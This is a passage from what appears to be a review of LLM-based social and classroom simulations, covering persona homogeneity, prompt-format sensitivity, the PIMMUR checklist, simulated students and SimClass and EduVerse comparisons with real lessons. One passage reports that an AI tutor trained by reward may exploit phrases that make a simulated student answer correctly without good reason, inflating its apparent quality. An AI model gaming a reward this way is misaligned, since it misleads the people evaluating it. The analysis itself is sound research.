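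The simulation produces an adoption curve and a great deal of dialogue. If the curve rises too slowly, the modeller has no imitation parameter to increase, like q in the Bass model. The modeller can rewrite the personas, the memory module or the instructions, but can't easily say what these changes would correspond to in society. The agents are more lifelike than those in the Bass model, but it is harder to learn from them why a product spreads.

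One reply is that psychologists can't directly observe the rule a person follows either. They change one thing, hold the rest fixed and see what happens, and researchers can do the same with role agents. This is a good reply for claims about the simulation itself, but as with ablation, the results apply only to role agents until someone compares them with people.

Zeng and colleagues also limit their objection. They think language-model agents work well where the exact words matter, the talk happens in natural time and the characters should stay the same, as in classroom simulations and clinical role play. A trainee teacher can practise with a simulated difficult pupil without a theory of why the pupil is difficult. The objection applies to someone who uses the same simulation to find out why pupils stop asking questions, because that requires a theory of the pupils' behaviour.

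### The average persona

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, object that the agents are too alike. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours common responses over rare ones. The model therefore tends to act as an "average persona", even when the instructions describe different people. In one evacuation simulation they cite, agents with different personas took surprisingly similar paths.

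They recommend checking two quantities against human data. The *mean* shows whether the agents' typical behaviour is right, and the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, shows whether they differ from each other as much as people do. An invented example, based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's idea of thresholds, shows why both matter. Suppose each pupil will ask a question only after a certain number of classmates have asked one.

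| | Thresholds of the five pupils | Mean | Variance | Pupils who end up asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real class | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Simulation C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the real class, the boldest pupil asks a question first, which encourages the second, and so on until all five have asked. In Simulation C, the pupils are as bold on average as in the real class, but none is bold enough to ask first, so nobody asks. In Simulation D, the pupils have no inhibitions, so all five ask. An observer who only counted how many pupils asked a question would choose D as the realistic simulation, although the mean and variance of its pupils' boldness are both wrong.

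Wu and colleagues call C's problem low variance with an aligned mean, and they think such a simulation can still be useful for studying broad group patterns. They illustrate the problem with a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 often chose 33, 50 and 66, which are also popular with people, but it chose the numbers between them much less often than people do. D's problem, low variance with a mean that is also wrong, is more serious because even the typical agent is a poor guide to the typical person.

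They also reviewed 21 studies from 2023 to 2025, 14 of which compared the agents with some kind of human data. All 14 compared the means, but only nine compared the variances, and seven of those nine found less variety among the agents than among people. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions where differences between people matter a great deal, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these nine compared both the mean and the variance.

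The best reply is that some group patterns don't need much variety among individuals. In Schelling's model, all households follow the same rule and the town still becomes segregated, and a language-model version produced segregation too. More optimistic researchers, such as Anthis and colleagues, treat the lack of diversity as a problem to manage rather than a reason to give up. Wu and colleagues accept much of this and note that 18 of the 21 studies claimed only broad group patterns. Still, this defence works poorly for lessons, because much of a teacher's work is handling pupils as different as Ana and Ema.

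### Details that should make no difference

Studies of language-model agents sometimes contradict each other. Wu and colleagues give an example: Fontana and colleagues found that models such as GPT-3.5 were very forgiving in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while Akata and colleagues found that models could permanently refuse to cooperate after one betrayal. Different models or games may explain this, but small choices in how researchers write the prompt may matter too.

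In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. Two agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, they got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers changed only whether the persona was written as a paragraph, a descriptive list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

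With GPT-5.2, agents whose persona was written as a list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents whose persona was written as a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. The persona's format would therefore determine whether a researcher using GPT-5.2 concluded that self-interested agents learn to cooperate. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had much less effect.

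A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. The change of format shifted cooperation by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, but by an average of 27 points when GPT-5.2 played against four opponents with fixed strategies. When two agents react to each other's choices, a small tendency can grow. Interaction also increased the effect in the Claude and Gemini models, but reduced it in DeepSeek.

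The Prisoner's Dilemma may be an extreme case, since each player has only two options and one defection can set off many more. In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues also had 100 agents discuss AI regulation on a simulated social network. Rewriting the personas from bullet points to prose changed the share of interactions that were between agents on the same side by 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. The three formats also may not be equivalent, as a list may stress the goal of winning more than a paragraph does.

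A common reply is that every method has this problem. Experiments on people depend on the sample, the measurements and the wording of the questions, and older agent-based models depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have ways of dealing with it, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable choices. They want the same for language-model simulations, with stricter checks for stronger claims.

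Another difficulty with the reply is that a realistic simulation should react to the same wording that people react to, and in the same way. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models may not capture people's biases in response to survey wording. An agent that ignores a loaded question but changes its behaviour because of bullet points is not sensitive in the way people are.

### Six conditions that most studies break

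*The PIMMUR Principles* turns objections like these into a checklist of six principles, whose initials form the name, and applies it to 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents say or do, and not just to a summary from the researcher | 92.6% |
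| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data from real people, and not just on a theoretical model | 36.1% |

91.1 per cent of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 studies (2.4 per cent) met all six. The rest did not report enough information to decide. The percentages in the table exclude missing information, so the true rates are probably lower.

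The first three rates are high partly because the tests are easy, and CGMI would pass all three. A study passes the Profile test, for example, if its agents have any one of six kinds of description, such as an occupation or a personality, even if they all behave alike.

Minimal-Control is harder to judge. Six language models checked the prompts for steering, and they agreed only moderately with human judges. The models tended to count Big Five personality traits as steering, while the human judges considered them a legitimate way to make agents different. *The PIMMUR Principles* says that whether such traits count as steering depends on the research question. By that standard, a study of how teachers handle quiet pupils can call Samantha introverted, but a study whose finding is that Samantha is quiet cannot.

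To test for Unawareness, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the study was about. The models were right 65.2 per cent of the time. Older models scored 50.8 per cent in a pilot, which suggests that the problem grows as models improve, but the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers.

The researchers also repeated five published experiments with the violations removed, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024. In one on fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. In another, agents had seemed to follow balance theory, which predicts, for example, that two people with a common enemy will be friends. The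 share of three-agent groups that were balanced fell from 61 to 34 per cent when agents had to work out from conversation who liked whom.

The fake-news result is strong, because researchers can't discover a bias in agents they have instructed to show it. The balance result is less clear. The original agents received a list of everyone's relationships, and the new ones may simply have misjudged some of those relationships. But the original agents sometimes named balance theory in their reasoning, so contamination probably explains part of the difference.

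But human participants also guess what an experiment is about. *The PIMMUR Principles* itself cites a 1959 study in which the psychologist Martin Orne found the expected effect only among people who could state the hypothesis. A model that can name an experiment when asked also may not use that knowledge while playing a role. And breaking a principle doesn't make a finding false. One simulation of how friendships form broke three of the principles by having agents choose friends from a list of names and friend counts. When agents had to talk to each other instead, the main result held, and a few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest.

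Classroom simulations also have this problem, even though they have no single famous result for a model to recognise. Textbooks on teaching describe the IRF sequence, so a model may produce it in a simulated lesson because it learned it from those descriptions. A better test would look for features of real lessons that the textbooks leave out or get wrong.

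## The view that validity depends on the use

On the third view, a simulation is valid only for a particular purpose. Builders and sceptics both tend to ask instead whether a simulation is realistic in general. Educational testing already ties validity to purpose. For example, a reading test may be good enough for placing a child in a reading group but still be a bad way to judge the child's teacher.

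Yuan and colleagues apply this idea to simulated students. A simulated student may reproduce a real pupil's performance (which questions the pupil gets wrong, and how), learning (how the answers change with teaching), or what they call human aspects, such as personality, motivation and anxiety. They want designers to state which of these a simulation is meant to reproduce, and for which subject, pupils and setting, and then to test whether it does. Even if simulated students get as many questions wrong in a maths test as real pupils do, we still don't know whether they ask for help the way real pupils do.

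### A pupil who knows too much

Their main worry is the *competence paradox*, in which a model that knows the answer has to act as someone who doesn't. A language model playing a child who has never learned to add fractions still knows the method, so it may correct itself a turn later without being taught, which a real child couldn't do. Its mistakes may also be random rather than the result of a misunderstanding.

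Take an invented pupil, Nadia, who adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms:

a/b + c/d = (a + c)/(b + d)

Nadia thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Yuan and colleagues would require three things of a simulated Nadia. She has to make this mistake wherever it applies, so that 1/4 + 2/3 comes out as 3/7. Her explanations have to fit the mistake and stay the same when the teacher rewords the sum as a question about pizza. She also has to perform at her normal level outside this topic, so she can add 7 and 5 but never mentions a common denominator.

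To make this checkable, they ask designers for an *Epistemic State Specification*, a statement of what the simulated pupil knows and can use at a given moment, where the pupil's errors come from, and how any of this changes. The specification has five levels.

| Level | What the designer specifies | Nadia at this level |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | Nothing definite | The prompt calls her "weak at fractions". She may write 2/5 in one turn and explain common denominators in the next. |
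| E1, static bounded | A fixed limit on what she knows | The prompt says that she can't add fractions with different denominators, and teaching doesn't change this. |
| E2, curriculum-indexed | A state that an outside signal updates | A mastery score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 after an exercise. She then makes fewer mistakes, but of no particular kind. |
| E3, misconception-structured | The faulty rule that produces the errors | The program applies her rule to every such sum until some specified event replaces it. |
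| E4, calibrated or learned | Errors and changes fitted to human data | Records of real pupils with the same misconception determine how likely she is to drop it after a given explanation. |

The difference between E3 and E4 shows when the teacher asks Nadia for 1/2 + 1/2. Her rule gives 2/4, so two halves make a half. A real pupil might give up the rule, decide that this sum is a special case, or not notice the problem. At E3 the designer chooses which of these happens, and the choice may be wrong even if Nadia's earlier mistakes were realistic.

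The levels make vague claims testable, since anyone can give Nadia 20 similar sums and count how often she follows her rule. But they don't fit well with the idea that validity depends on the use. Yuan and colleagues let a system claim a level only if it also meets the criteria for the levels below. E2 requires pupils to be able to learn, yet they place a system called Generative Students at E3 without describing any way for its pupils to do so. Those pupils answer multiple-choice questions to help teachers find badly written ones, which doesn't require them to learn. The levels put two separate things on one scale, where a pupil's errors come from and whether the pupil changes, and a designer may need only one of them.

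The October 2026 review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* calls this position *intended-use validity*. Depending on the use, a simulated student may have to make realistic errors, succeed as often as a real student of the same ability, or respond realistically to changes in what the tutor does. A simulator good enough for ranking questions by difficulty may be useless for evaluating Socratic tutoring, in which the tutor asks leading questions instead of explaining. The review therefore recommends that researchers state what they validated, against what, and for which use.

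The review cites Yuan and colleagues for the link between validity and use, an idea they call "goal-aligned fidelity". It lists their work among ways of validating simulated students, but their paper is theoretical and they did not test a simulator. The review and the paper therefore offer a single argument, and any evidence for it has to come from simulations built for a purpose.

### Good enough for a pilot

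Anthis and colleagues give the most permissive version of this argument in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They think simulated participants are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. They accept much of the sceptics' case and list five problems: too little diversity, bias in how models portray some groups, sycophancy (a tendency to please the user), alienness (humanlike results produced in an unhuman way), and poor generalisation to new situations. But they consider all five tractable. A pilot can tolerate such faults better than a final study, provided a study of real people follows.

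How safe this is depends on which of the simulation's mistakes the later study can reveal. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas for teaching fractions, can afford to try only three in schools, and uses a simulation to choose them. The school trial will expose the error if the simulation overrates one of those three, but if it underrates a good idea, nobody will find out because the idea will never be tried. Researchers who use simulations to rule out ideas should therefore sometimes also test one that was rejected.

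### One simulator for each learner

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated students for a specific use, training AI tutors. They built 60 simulators, one for each of 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students.

A single learner usually leaves too few records to train a model on, so the researchers trained in two stages. They first trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the pooled records of 100 chess players, or of 200 learners in each of the other subjects. This taught it the common mistakes and how to turn a tutor's comment into a new answer. They then trained each copy of the model further on one person's records (about 1,000 in chess, 153 in maths and 73 in English) and tested it on that person's later records.

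They used two scores, each from 0 to 1. *Behavioural fidelity* measures how well the simulator matches what the learner did. In chess, it is the share of positions in which the simulator chooses the player's actual move. In maths, it is the share of questions on which the simulator picks the student's actual answer, right or wrong, from four options. In English, it compares the rate and kinds of mistakes in the essays. *Guidance responsiveness* measures how often the simulator gives the correct answer after a wrong answer and a tutor's comment on it.

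| | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

GPT-5.4 is a much larger general-purpose model, which the researchers prompted with a description of each learner. StudentSim beat it on every score, but some of the gaps in fidelity are less meaningful than they seem. In chess, StudentSim also received five likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human moves, and GPT-5.4 did not. The fairer comparison is with Maia2 alone, which scored 0.454. In maths, StudentSim's lead over GPT-5.4 is about 26 answers out of 990.

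The two scores can diverge because a simulator may have one ability without the other. Maia2 is fairly good at predicting players' moves, but it can't read a tutor's comment, and its responsiveness was only 0.272. GPT-5.4 follows comments well but starts from mistakes that the player wouldn't have made.

They can also diverge because the researchers score responsiveness against the correct answer rather than what the learner did next. Suppose real students correct 60 of 100 wrong answers after an explanation. A simulator that copied them perfectly would score 0.60, while one that understood every explanation at once would score 1.00. So a higher score may mean a less realistic student. The data aren't enough to tell whether this happened in StudentSim. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the tutor's comments afterwards, so no real learner had responded to them. In English, the target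 was the teacher's correction, regardless of what the learner wrote next.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this choice. They want a simulated student that tells a tutor when the tutor's guidance was in the right direction, and they leave the comparison with real students' responses to later studies. The use-dependent view allows this, as long as nobody treats 0.918 as a measure of how maths students respond to teaching.

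They also tested the intended use in chess. An AI tutor commented on a real player's bad move, a simulated student chose a new move, and the tutor's reward depended on how much better the new move was. Eight competitive chess players then rated the advice of three tutors without knowing which was which. The players found no seriously misleading error in 90.5 per cent of the replies from the tutor trained with StudentSim, compared with 71.6 per cent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7 per cent for one without this training.

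However, the StudentSim reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. One penalised false descriptions of the board, and the other rewarded a Socratic style. Two of the raters' three measures, factual accuracy and how well the advice suited a student who prefers Socratic teaching, were close to what these parts rewarded. On the third, the quality of the guidance, the gap was smaller, at 3.31 against 3.08 out of 5. Yang and colleagues reply that the extra parts work only because they read the trained simulator's internal states. That may be a good reason to use the simulator, but a model's knowledge of where the pieces are has little to do with whether it behaves like a student. The experiment also used the pooled model instead of the individual simulators, and it did not measure whether anyone became better at chess.

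### A discussion aid and a chatbot, tried on simulated groups

Two studies from 2026 used simulated groups to test something before anyone tried it on people. Wu, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds*, tested a *scaffold*, a temporary support for learners. They wanted a way to predict the result of a study, because studying a new scaffold can take months and hundreds of participants, and often the scaffold doesn't work.

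GPT-4o played a teacher and five students, who discussed classical Chinese poems in ten tasks. In one version the students replied directly, and in the other they first thought about the poem, the teacher's instructions, the other students' points and what "unique insights or questions" they could offer. When the students thought first, repetitive contributions per task fell from 16.3 to 9.9, contributions with a new idea or perspective rose from 9.1 to 13.5, and rebuttals rose from 0.5 to 1.7.

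The researchers checked that the coding, most of which GPT-4o did, agreed with human coders, and found that the results fitted a theory that learners gain more when they construct ideas and build on each other's. They conclude that the simulation has ecological validity, meaning that it reflects what happens in real settings. But no human students took part, and the prompt asked the agents for something unique before the coders looked for new ideas. The researchers also assumed the agents would follow the scaffold strictly. Real students may skip the thinking, or do it and still say nothing, which is one of the main reasons scaffolds fail. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that the scaffold changes what GPT-4o writes when GPT-4o follows it.

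In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated a class of 20 to see what happens to it when stressed pupils can confide in a chatbot. Only part of the simulation uses a language model. Fixed rules determine when pupils chat, quarrel or seek help, and a pupil who turns to the chatbot sends one of three prewritten messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the chatbot's reply in one of six styles, such as affirming, solution-oriented or blaming. In a second call, the same model reads the exchange and changes the pupil's scores for stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI.

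The researchers ran all six styles, and a class without a chatbot, for 50 days in each of ten simulated classrooms, and decided in advance how to judge the differences. In all ten, the affirming and inciting chatbots left pupils less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than having no chatbot did. The direction of these differences stayed the same when the researchers scaled the model's changes to the scores down to 30% of their size. An earlier version's main finding, that an affirming chatbot lowers stress, was not robust, because the effect was small and reversed when they scaled down the changes.

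Some of the surviving result comes from the simulation's rules. A pupil who tells a friend about a worry gains 0.02 in self-reliance, and one who keeps the worry private gains 0.03, so self-reliance can never fall without a chatbot. Each visit to the chatbot replaces one of these gains with whatever change the model outputs. Tamai and Dan point this out, and write that their scores don't measure effects on human users. They validated how stable the result is within the simulation, and claim little more than that. Their pupils are less lifelike than those in the poetry study, but readers can better judge how far to trust their study.

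### What three uses need

Rehearsal for teachers, training for an AI tutor and the forecast of a school reform put quite different demands on a simulated class.

| Use | What has to be right | What can be wrong | A direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal for teachers | How a range of pupils react to the teacher, including slow or failed learning | Which real child would say what | Whether teachers who practised on it do better with real pupils than teachers who practised another way |
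| Training a tutor | Which of two explanations helps a given student more | Personality and small talk, unless the tutor has to respond to them | Whether real students learn more from the resulting tutor |
| Forecasting a reform | The direction and size of the change across whole classes | Individual replies and individual pupils | Whether it predicts trials whose results the model can't have read |

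When trainee teachers use Nadia for rehearsal, she has to be hard enough to teach. If she drops her misconception after one hint, a trainee will learn that one hint is enough. Yuan and colleagues call such a simulator a "pedagogical placebo", because the practice feels useful but leaves out the slow progress of real pupils. But Nadia doesn't have to match any particular child, and trainees will later teach real pupils, which may correct a false impression.

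An AI tutor in training needs a more robust Nadia than a trainee teacher does. The tutor tries out thousands of replies and keeps those that earn a reward, so it is likely to find any phrase that makes her give the right answer without good reason. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* lists several such faults, including fake confusion and leaked answers, and notes that all of them make the tutor look better than it is. A trainee teacher who has a few conversations with Nadia may never come across such a phrase. StudentSim's high responsiveness could therefore be harmless early in a tutor's training but a problem by the end, once the tutor has adapted to a student who is easy to teach.

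A ministry that wants to forecast what happens when schools teach fractions a year later needs the average effect and perhaps the spread between classes, but it doesn't need a convincing Nadia. It also needs things that few classroom simulations contain, such as teachers who change their lessons in response and parents who pay for private tuition. If the ministry acts on the forecast, no later stage will catch its mistakes. Forecasting depends most on the last of the five standards of realism described earlier, that the simulation responds to a change as people do. None of the simulations in this section has passed a test of that standard against real people.

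### Choosing the purpose afterwards

The obvious weakness of this view is that almost any simulation is useful for something, so researchers can change the stated purpose after a simulation fails. If simulated pupils don't learn like real ones, researchers can say the simulation was for practising conversation, and if a forecast fails, they can say it was exploratory.

GPTeach lets new teaching assistants practise on simulated programming students. According to Yuan and colleagues, the students sometimes solved the problem too quickly, but the main value lay in the social pressure of the situation. This is a fair assessment if the designers had that purpose from the start. If they also wanted realistic beginners, the tool failed at one of its aims, and calling it a success means changing the standard afterwards. The result looks the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know what the designers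 said beforehand about their aims.

The poetry study has a related problem, although its purpose never changed. The researchers set out to predict whether a scaffold would work, but tested whether the simulated talk fitted a theory of learning. A simulation could pass this much easier test and still be useless for prediction, so stating a purpose helps only if the test matches it.

Researchers can guard against both problems by writing down the use, the human data and the passing score before they run the simulation. The passing score should also depend on what people would do without the simulation. For the scaffold, one could take ten that researchers have already tried on students, preferably in unpublished studies, and compare the simulation's predictions of which ones worked with those of a few experienced teachers. If the teachers predict as well, there is little reason to use the simulation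 for that purpose, however lifelike its discussions are. Such commitments can make researchers give up a finding, as Tamai and Dan's decision rules did with their most striking one, but those rules covered only comparisons within the simulation.

But advance commitments don't bind the next user. Yang and colleagues have released the code for their tests so that others can score new simulators the same way. Someone who wants to rehearse lessons or forecast a reform may then choose the simulator that scores highest on responsiveness, and so get the simulated student that agrees with the teacher most quickly.

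## Do simulated lessons match real lessons?

CGMI reports FIAS figures without a human lesson to compare them with. SimClass and EduVerse report human figures next to their own, and both describe a resemblance. In each case one summary number agrees well, but the numbers it summarizes do not.

### SimClass beside human teachers

SimClass taught two online courses to university students, one on the development of AI and one on study skills and stress. More than 400 students took part, and 118 finished every chapter. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten of these students from each course and had GPT-4 sort the talk in their classes into FIAS categories. For comparison, they used figures on expert and novice human teachers from a 2023 article by another team.

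| | SimClass, AI course | SimClass, study skills | Expert teachers | Novice teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher talk share | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.771 | 0.826 |
| Indirect-to-direct ratio | 0.058 | 0.124 | 1.473 | 0.885 |
| Pupil initiation ratio | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.121 | 0.106 |

Teachers' share of the talk in SimClass was close to that in the human classes, and in the AI course it almost equalled the novice teachers' share. The other two measures differed widely. In SimClass, direct teacher talk outweighed indirect talk by at least eight to one, while the human teachers used the two about equally or favoured indirect talk. Students in SimClass initiated about nine-tenths of what they said, compared with about a tenth in the human classes.

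These three measures show how 100 contributions would divide up. If T is the teacher's share and r is the indirect-to-direct ratio, indirect talk makes up T × r / (1 + r) of the 100. For the AI course, that is 81.6 × 0.058 / 1.058, or about 4.5.

| Per 100 contributions | SimClass, AI course | SimClass, study skills | Expert teachers | Novice teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect teacher talk | 4.5 | 9.5 | 45.9 | 38.8 |
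| Direct teacher talk | 77.1 | 76.8 | 31.2 | 43.8 |
| Student responses | 1.9 | 1.1 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Student initiation | 16.5 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

For the AI course to match the novice teachers' lessons, 48 of every 100 contributions would have to move to a different row. For the study-skills course, the figure is 44. For the novices' lessons to match the experts', it is only 13.

The two mismatches probably have the same cause. The SimClass teacher mostly presents a prepared script and is prompted to carry on with encouraging words if nobody asks anything. Students therefore have few questions to respond to, so nearly everything they say counts as initiation. Zhang and colleagues accept that the script partly explains the low indirect-to-direct ratio, but they take the high initiation ratio as a sign of a "more democratic" class in which students feel comfortable speaking up. Some students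 were instructed to take that initiative, since the Inquisitive Mind was prompted to ask questions and the Deep Thinker to raise counterexamples.

### Why even the close figure is hard to interpret

Real people supplied some of the student talk in SimClass, and FIAS puts their messages in the same two categories as the agent classmates' messages. These students may also have behaved differently with agents than they would have with other people. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compares language learners' spoken conversations with human and AI partners. Conversations averaged 66.5 turns with people and 22.2 with the AI, but learners used more words per turn with the AI (18.0, compared with 12.1).

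The simulated lessons may also have matched real ones partly because of how the talk was counted. A Flanders observer tallies by time, so a long explanation counts many times. GPT-4 labelled a chat history instead, and probably gave each message one label. If so, counting by time would push the teacher's share well above 0.816 and away from the human figures, because the teacher's messages were probably much longer than the students'. In a later version of the AI course, the teacher's contributions averaged 353 words and the live student's 19.

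Zhang and colleagues left silence out of the figures for both SimClass and human lessons, so the comparison is at least consistent. But SimClass does have silences while the program waits for the learner to type, and without them the figures don't show whether the teacher gives anyone time to think.

Different coders worked on the two sides as well. To check GPT-4, one expert labelled 100 of the same items and agreed with it on 92. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about three-quarters of the contributions are direct teacher talk, mostly lecturing, which is easy to recognise. If the 100 items were a random sample and all eight disagreements fell among the other 23 or so, agreement on those would be only about 65 per cent. (Zhang and colleagues add that the eight cases were hard for the human to label too.)

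The human figures are also only one point in a wide range. *Investigating Teacher–Student Interaction Patterns* describes an Indonesian trainee teaching English to Thai students in Grade 12. The students did 44.94 per cent of the talking and the teacher 42.73 per cent. Counting only teacher and student talk, the teacher's share is 49 per cent. The expert and novice figures came from lessons that SimClass was not trying to reproduce, so we can't learn from them what a human teacher would have done with the same slides and script.

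### Taking the classmates away

In the ablation described earlier, students took only the first chapter of a course. Without the agent classmates, the average length of the live students' messages fell from 18.9 words to 13.9 in the AI course, a drop of 26.5 per cent. In the study-skills course it fell from 15.5 words to 8.2. Zhang and colleagues report that drop as 45.2 per cent, but the printed averages give 47 per cent. The 48 students were split across three versions of the system and two courses, and the averages are given without any measure of how much individual students varied.

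In a short survey, the students rated the class with agent classmates higher for helping them understand and for its social side. Removing all interaction lowered every rating.

These results measure engagement, meaning how much the agents draw out a real learner. A simulated classmate could do that without being realistic, for example by never getting bored and always welcoming what the learner says. A realistic classmate might make the learner say less, by answering first or laughing at a mistake. Longer messages may even be a sign of less realism, since the language learners in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* spoke longer per turn to the AI than to people. The survey question on social presence, whether the interaction is "credible and engaging", comes closest to measuring realism, but a student who found it engaging but not credible couldn't report that.

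For a teaching product, engagement may be what matters. In the AI course, students who sent more messages scored somewhat higher on the quizzes (r = 0.33). Zhang and colleagues conclude that interaction improved learning, but keener students may both write more and study more.

### EduVerse and the IRF sequence

EduVerse simulates Chinese lessons for pupils aged 13 and 14. GPT-4 writes what a teacher and six pupils say, and a smaller model, trained on more than 6,000 utterances from real classrooms, adjusts the pupils' style of speech. The lessons cover a piece of lyrical prose (*Spring*), an argumentative essay (*Dedication and Joy*) and a foreign story (*The Emperor's New Clothes*). The pupils sit in rows for a lecture, at two group tables, or at a round table.

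The main comparison with real lessons uses the *IRF rate*. A program divides the lesson into steps, typically 30 to 40. The rate is the share of these steps that contain a complete sequence of initiation, response and feedback.

| Text | Simulated, average of three layouts | Simulated, lecture layout only | Real class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrical prose | 0.336 | 0.432 | 0.486 |
| Argumentative essay | 0.554 | 0.639 | 0.417 |
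| Foreign fiction | 0.379 | 0.455 | 0.367 |
| Mean | 0.423 | 0.509 | 0.423 |

The overall means agree to three decimal places, and *EduVerse* treats the rates as closely matching. But the real class had the most IRF sequences in the prose lesson and the fewest in the fiction lesson, while the simulation had the most in the essay lesson and the fewest in the prose lesson. For individual texts, the simulated rate differs from the real one by 0.10 on average. Guessing 0.423 for every text would give an average error of only 0.04.

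The agreement in the means also depends on averaging over three seating plans. *EduVerse* describes the lecture layout as the one that mirrors a traditional classroom. For that layout alone, the simulated mean rises to 0.51.

The rates for real lessons are uncertain too. *EduVerse* doesn't give the number of real lessons, but there was probably one per text. The rate for prose, for instance, matches 18 complete sequences in 37 steps, and the rate for the essay matches 15 in 36. With so few steps, chance could easily move a rate up or down by 0.15. Another lesson on *Spring* might have had a lower rate than the essay, so there is only weak evidence against EduVerse from the order of the texts and for it from the equal means. The 50 real lessons that Xu, Shi and colleagues used for their own system are a much better basis for comparison, because they can show how much real lessons differ from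 each other.

The counts are also inconsistent. In the simulated lecture on the essay, the rates imply 23 complete sequences but only 20 steps in which the teacher initiated anything, even though every complete sequence needs an initiation by definition. The same mismatch occurs in all the simulated lessons on the essay and the story, so the program must have applied some other rule. According to the appendix, the high rate for the essay is due to the annotation protocol.

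Feedback is even harder to compare. The table in *EduVerse* gives a rate of 0.275 for the simulated prose lecture and 0.703 for the real one, but this gap may come entirely from dividing by different totals. The simulated figure fits a count of pupils (61 out of 6 pupils × 37 steps), while the real one fits a count of steps (26 out of 37). There is no real-lesson figure for pupils' responses.

EduVerse's plausible IRF rate also partly reflects its design. Its developers built each step around initiation, response and feedback, with a further stage in which pupils adjust their behaviour. The teacher agent chooses from a list of actions that includes asking questions, and its prompt recommends varying the type of action between steps.

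The rate also doesn't measure whether the turns make sense together. In one published excerpt from the essay lesson, a pupil called Liu Li is asleep with her head down when the teacher praises her improvement and tells her to keep participating. In another, Zhang Jie stands up and agrees with what "Zhang Jie" said. A reader would notice these faults immediately, but they may not change a count of initiations, responses and feedback.

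### What EduVerse's ablation leaves open

*EduVerse* also reports results without the style model and without the cognitive module that has pupils plan, monitor and adjust. The figures below are for the lecture layout.

| Text | Negative emotion, full system | Negative emotion, no style model | Higher-order thinking, full system | Higher-order thinking, no cognitive module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
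| Lyrical prose | 2.8% | 14.2% | 12.5% | 36.9% |
| Argumentative essay | 0.0% | 17.6% | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| Foreign fiction | 0.5% | 8.6% | 20.8% | 82.4% |

Both changes are large. Without the cognitive module, the pupils discussing the story spend most of the lesson analysing and evaluating like experts, so the module does seem to hold back a model that knows too much. (It is less clear what the other comparison removed, since the appendix describes it as local interaction rules and not as the style model.)

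*EduVerse* concludes that the complete system is more authentic, but the ablation doesn't compare it with a real class. Without knowing how often real pupils feel negative during a lecture, we can't tell whether 0 or 18 per cent is closer. The emotions are also self-reported, not inferred from the dialogue. After each action, the program prompts the model playing the pupil to label its own state as positive, negative or confused, and to pick a level of thinking from a list. To get comparable human data, researchers would have to interrupt real pupils with the same questions.

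### Newer comparisons

Many newer simulations are still judged against other simulations. In AgentSchool, Ye and colleagues crossed two kinds of simulated pupil with three kinds of teacher in a geography lesson and ran the combinations on five language models. The comparison can show which design produces richer traces of learning, but no real geography class took part. In the poetry study described earlier, Wu and colleagues found that the two versions of their discussion had a similar pace and density of information. They took this as validating the system's robustness, but both versions could be equally unlike a real discussion.

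*How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025), the most direct newer comparison, covers one-to-one tutoring. It codes human and simulated dialogues with the same IRF scheme and maps which kinds of turn tend to occur together. The human dialogues centre on a question, a factual response and feedback, while the simulated ones tend towards explanations followed by simple responses. This finding is more useful than a comparison of totals would be, because it shows what the simulated teacher does instead of teaching by questions.

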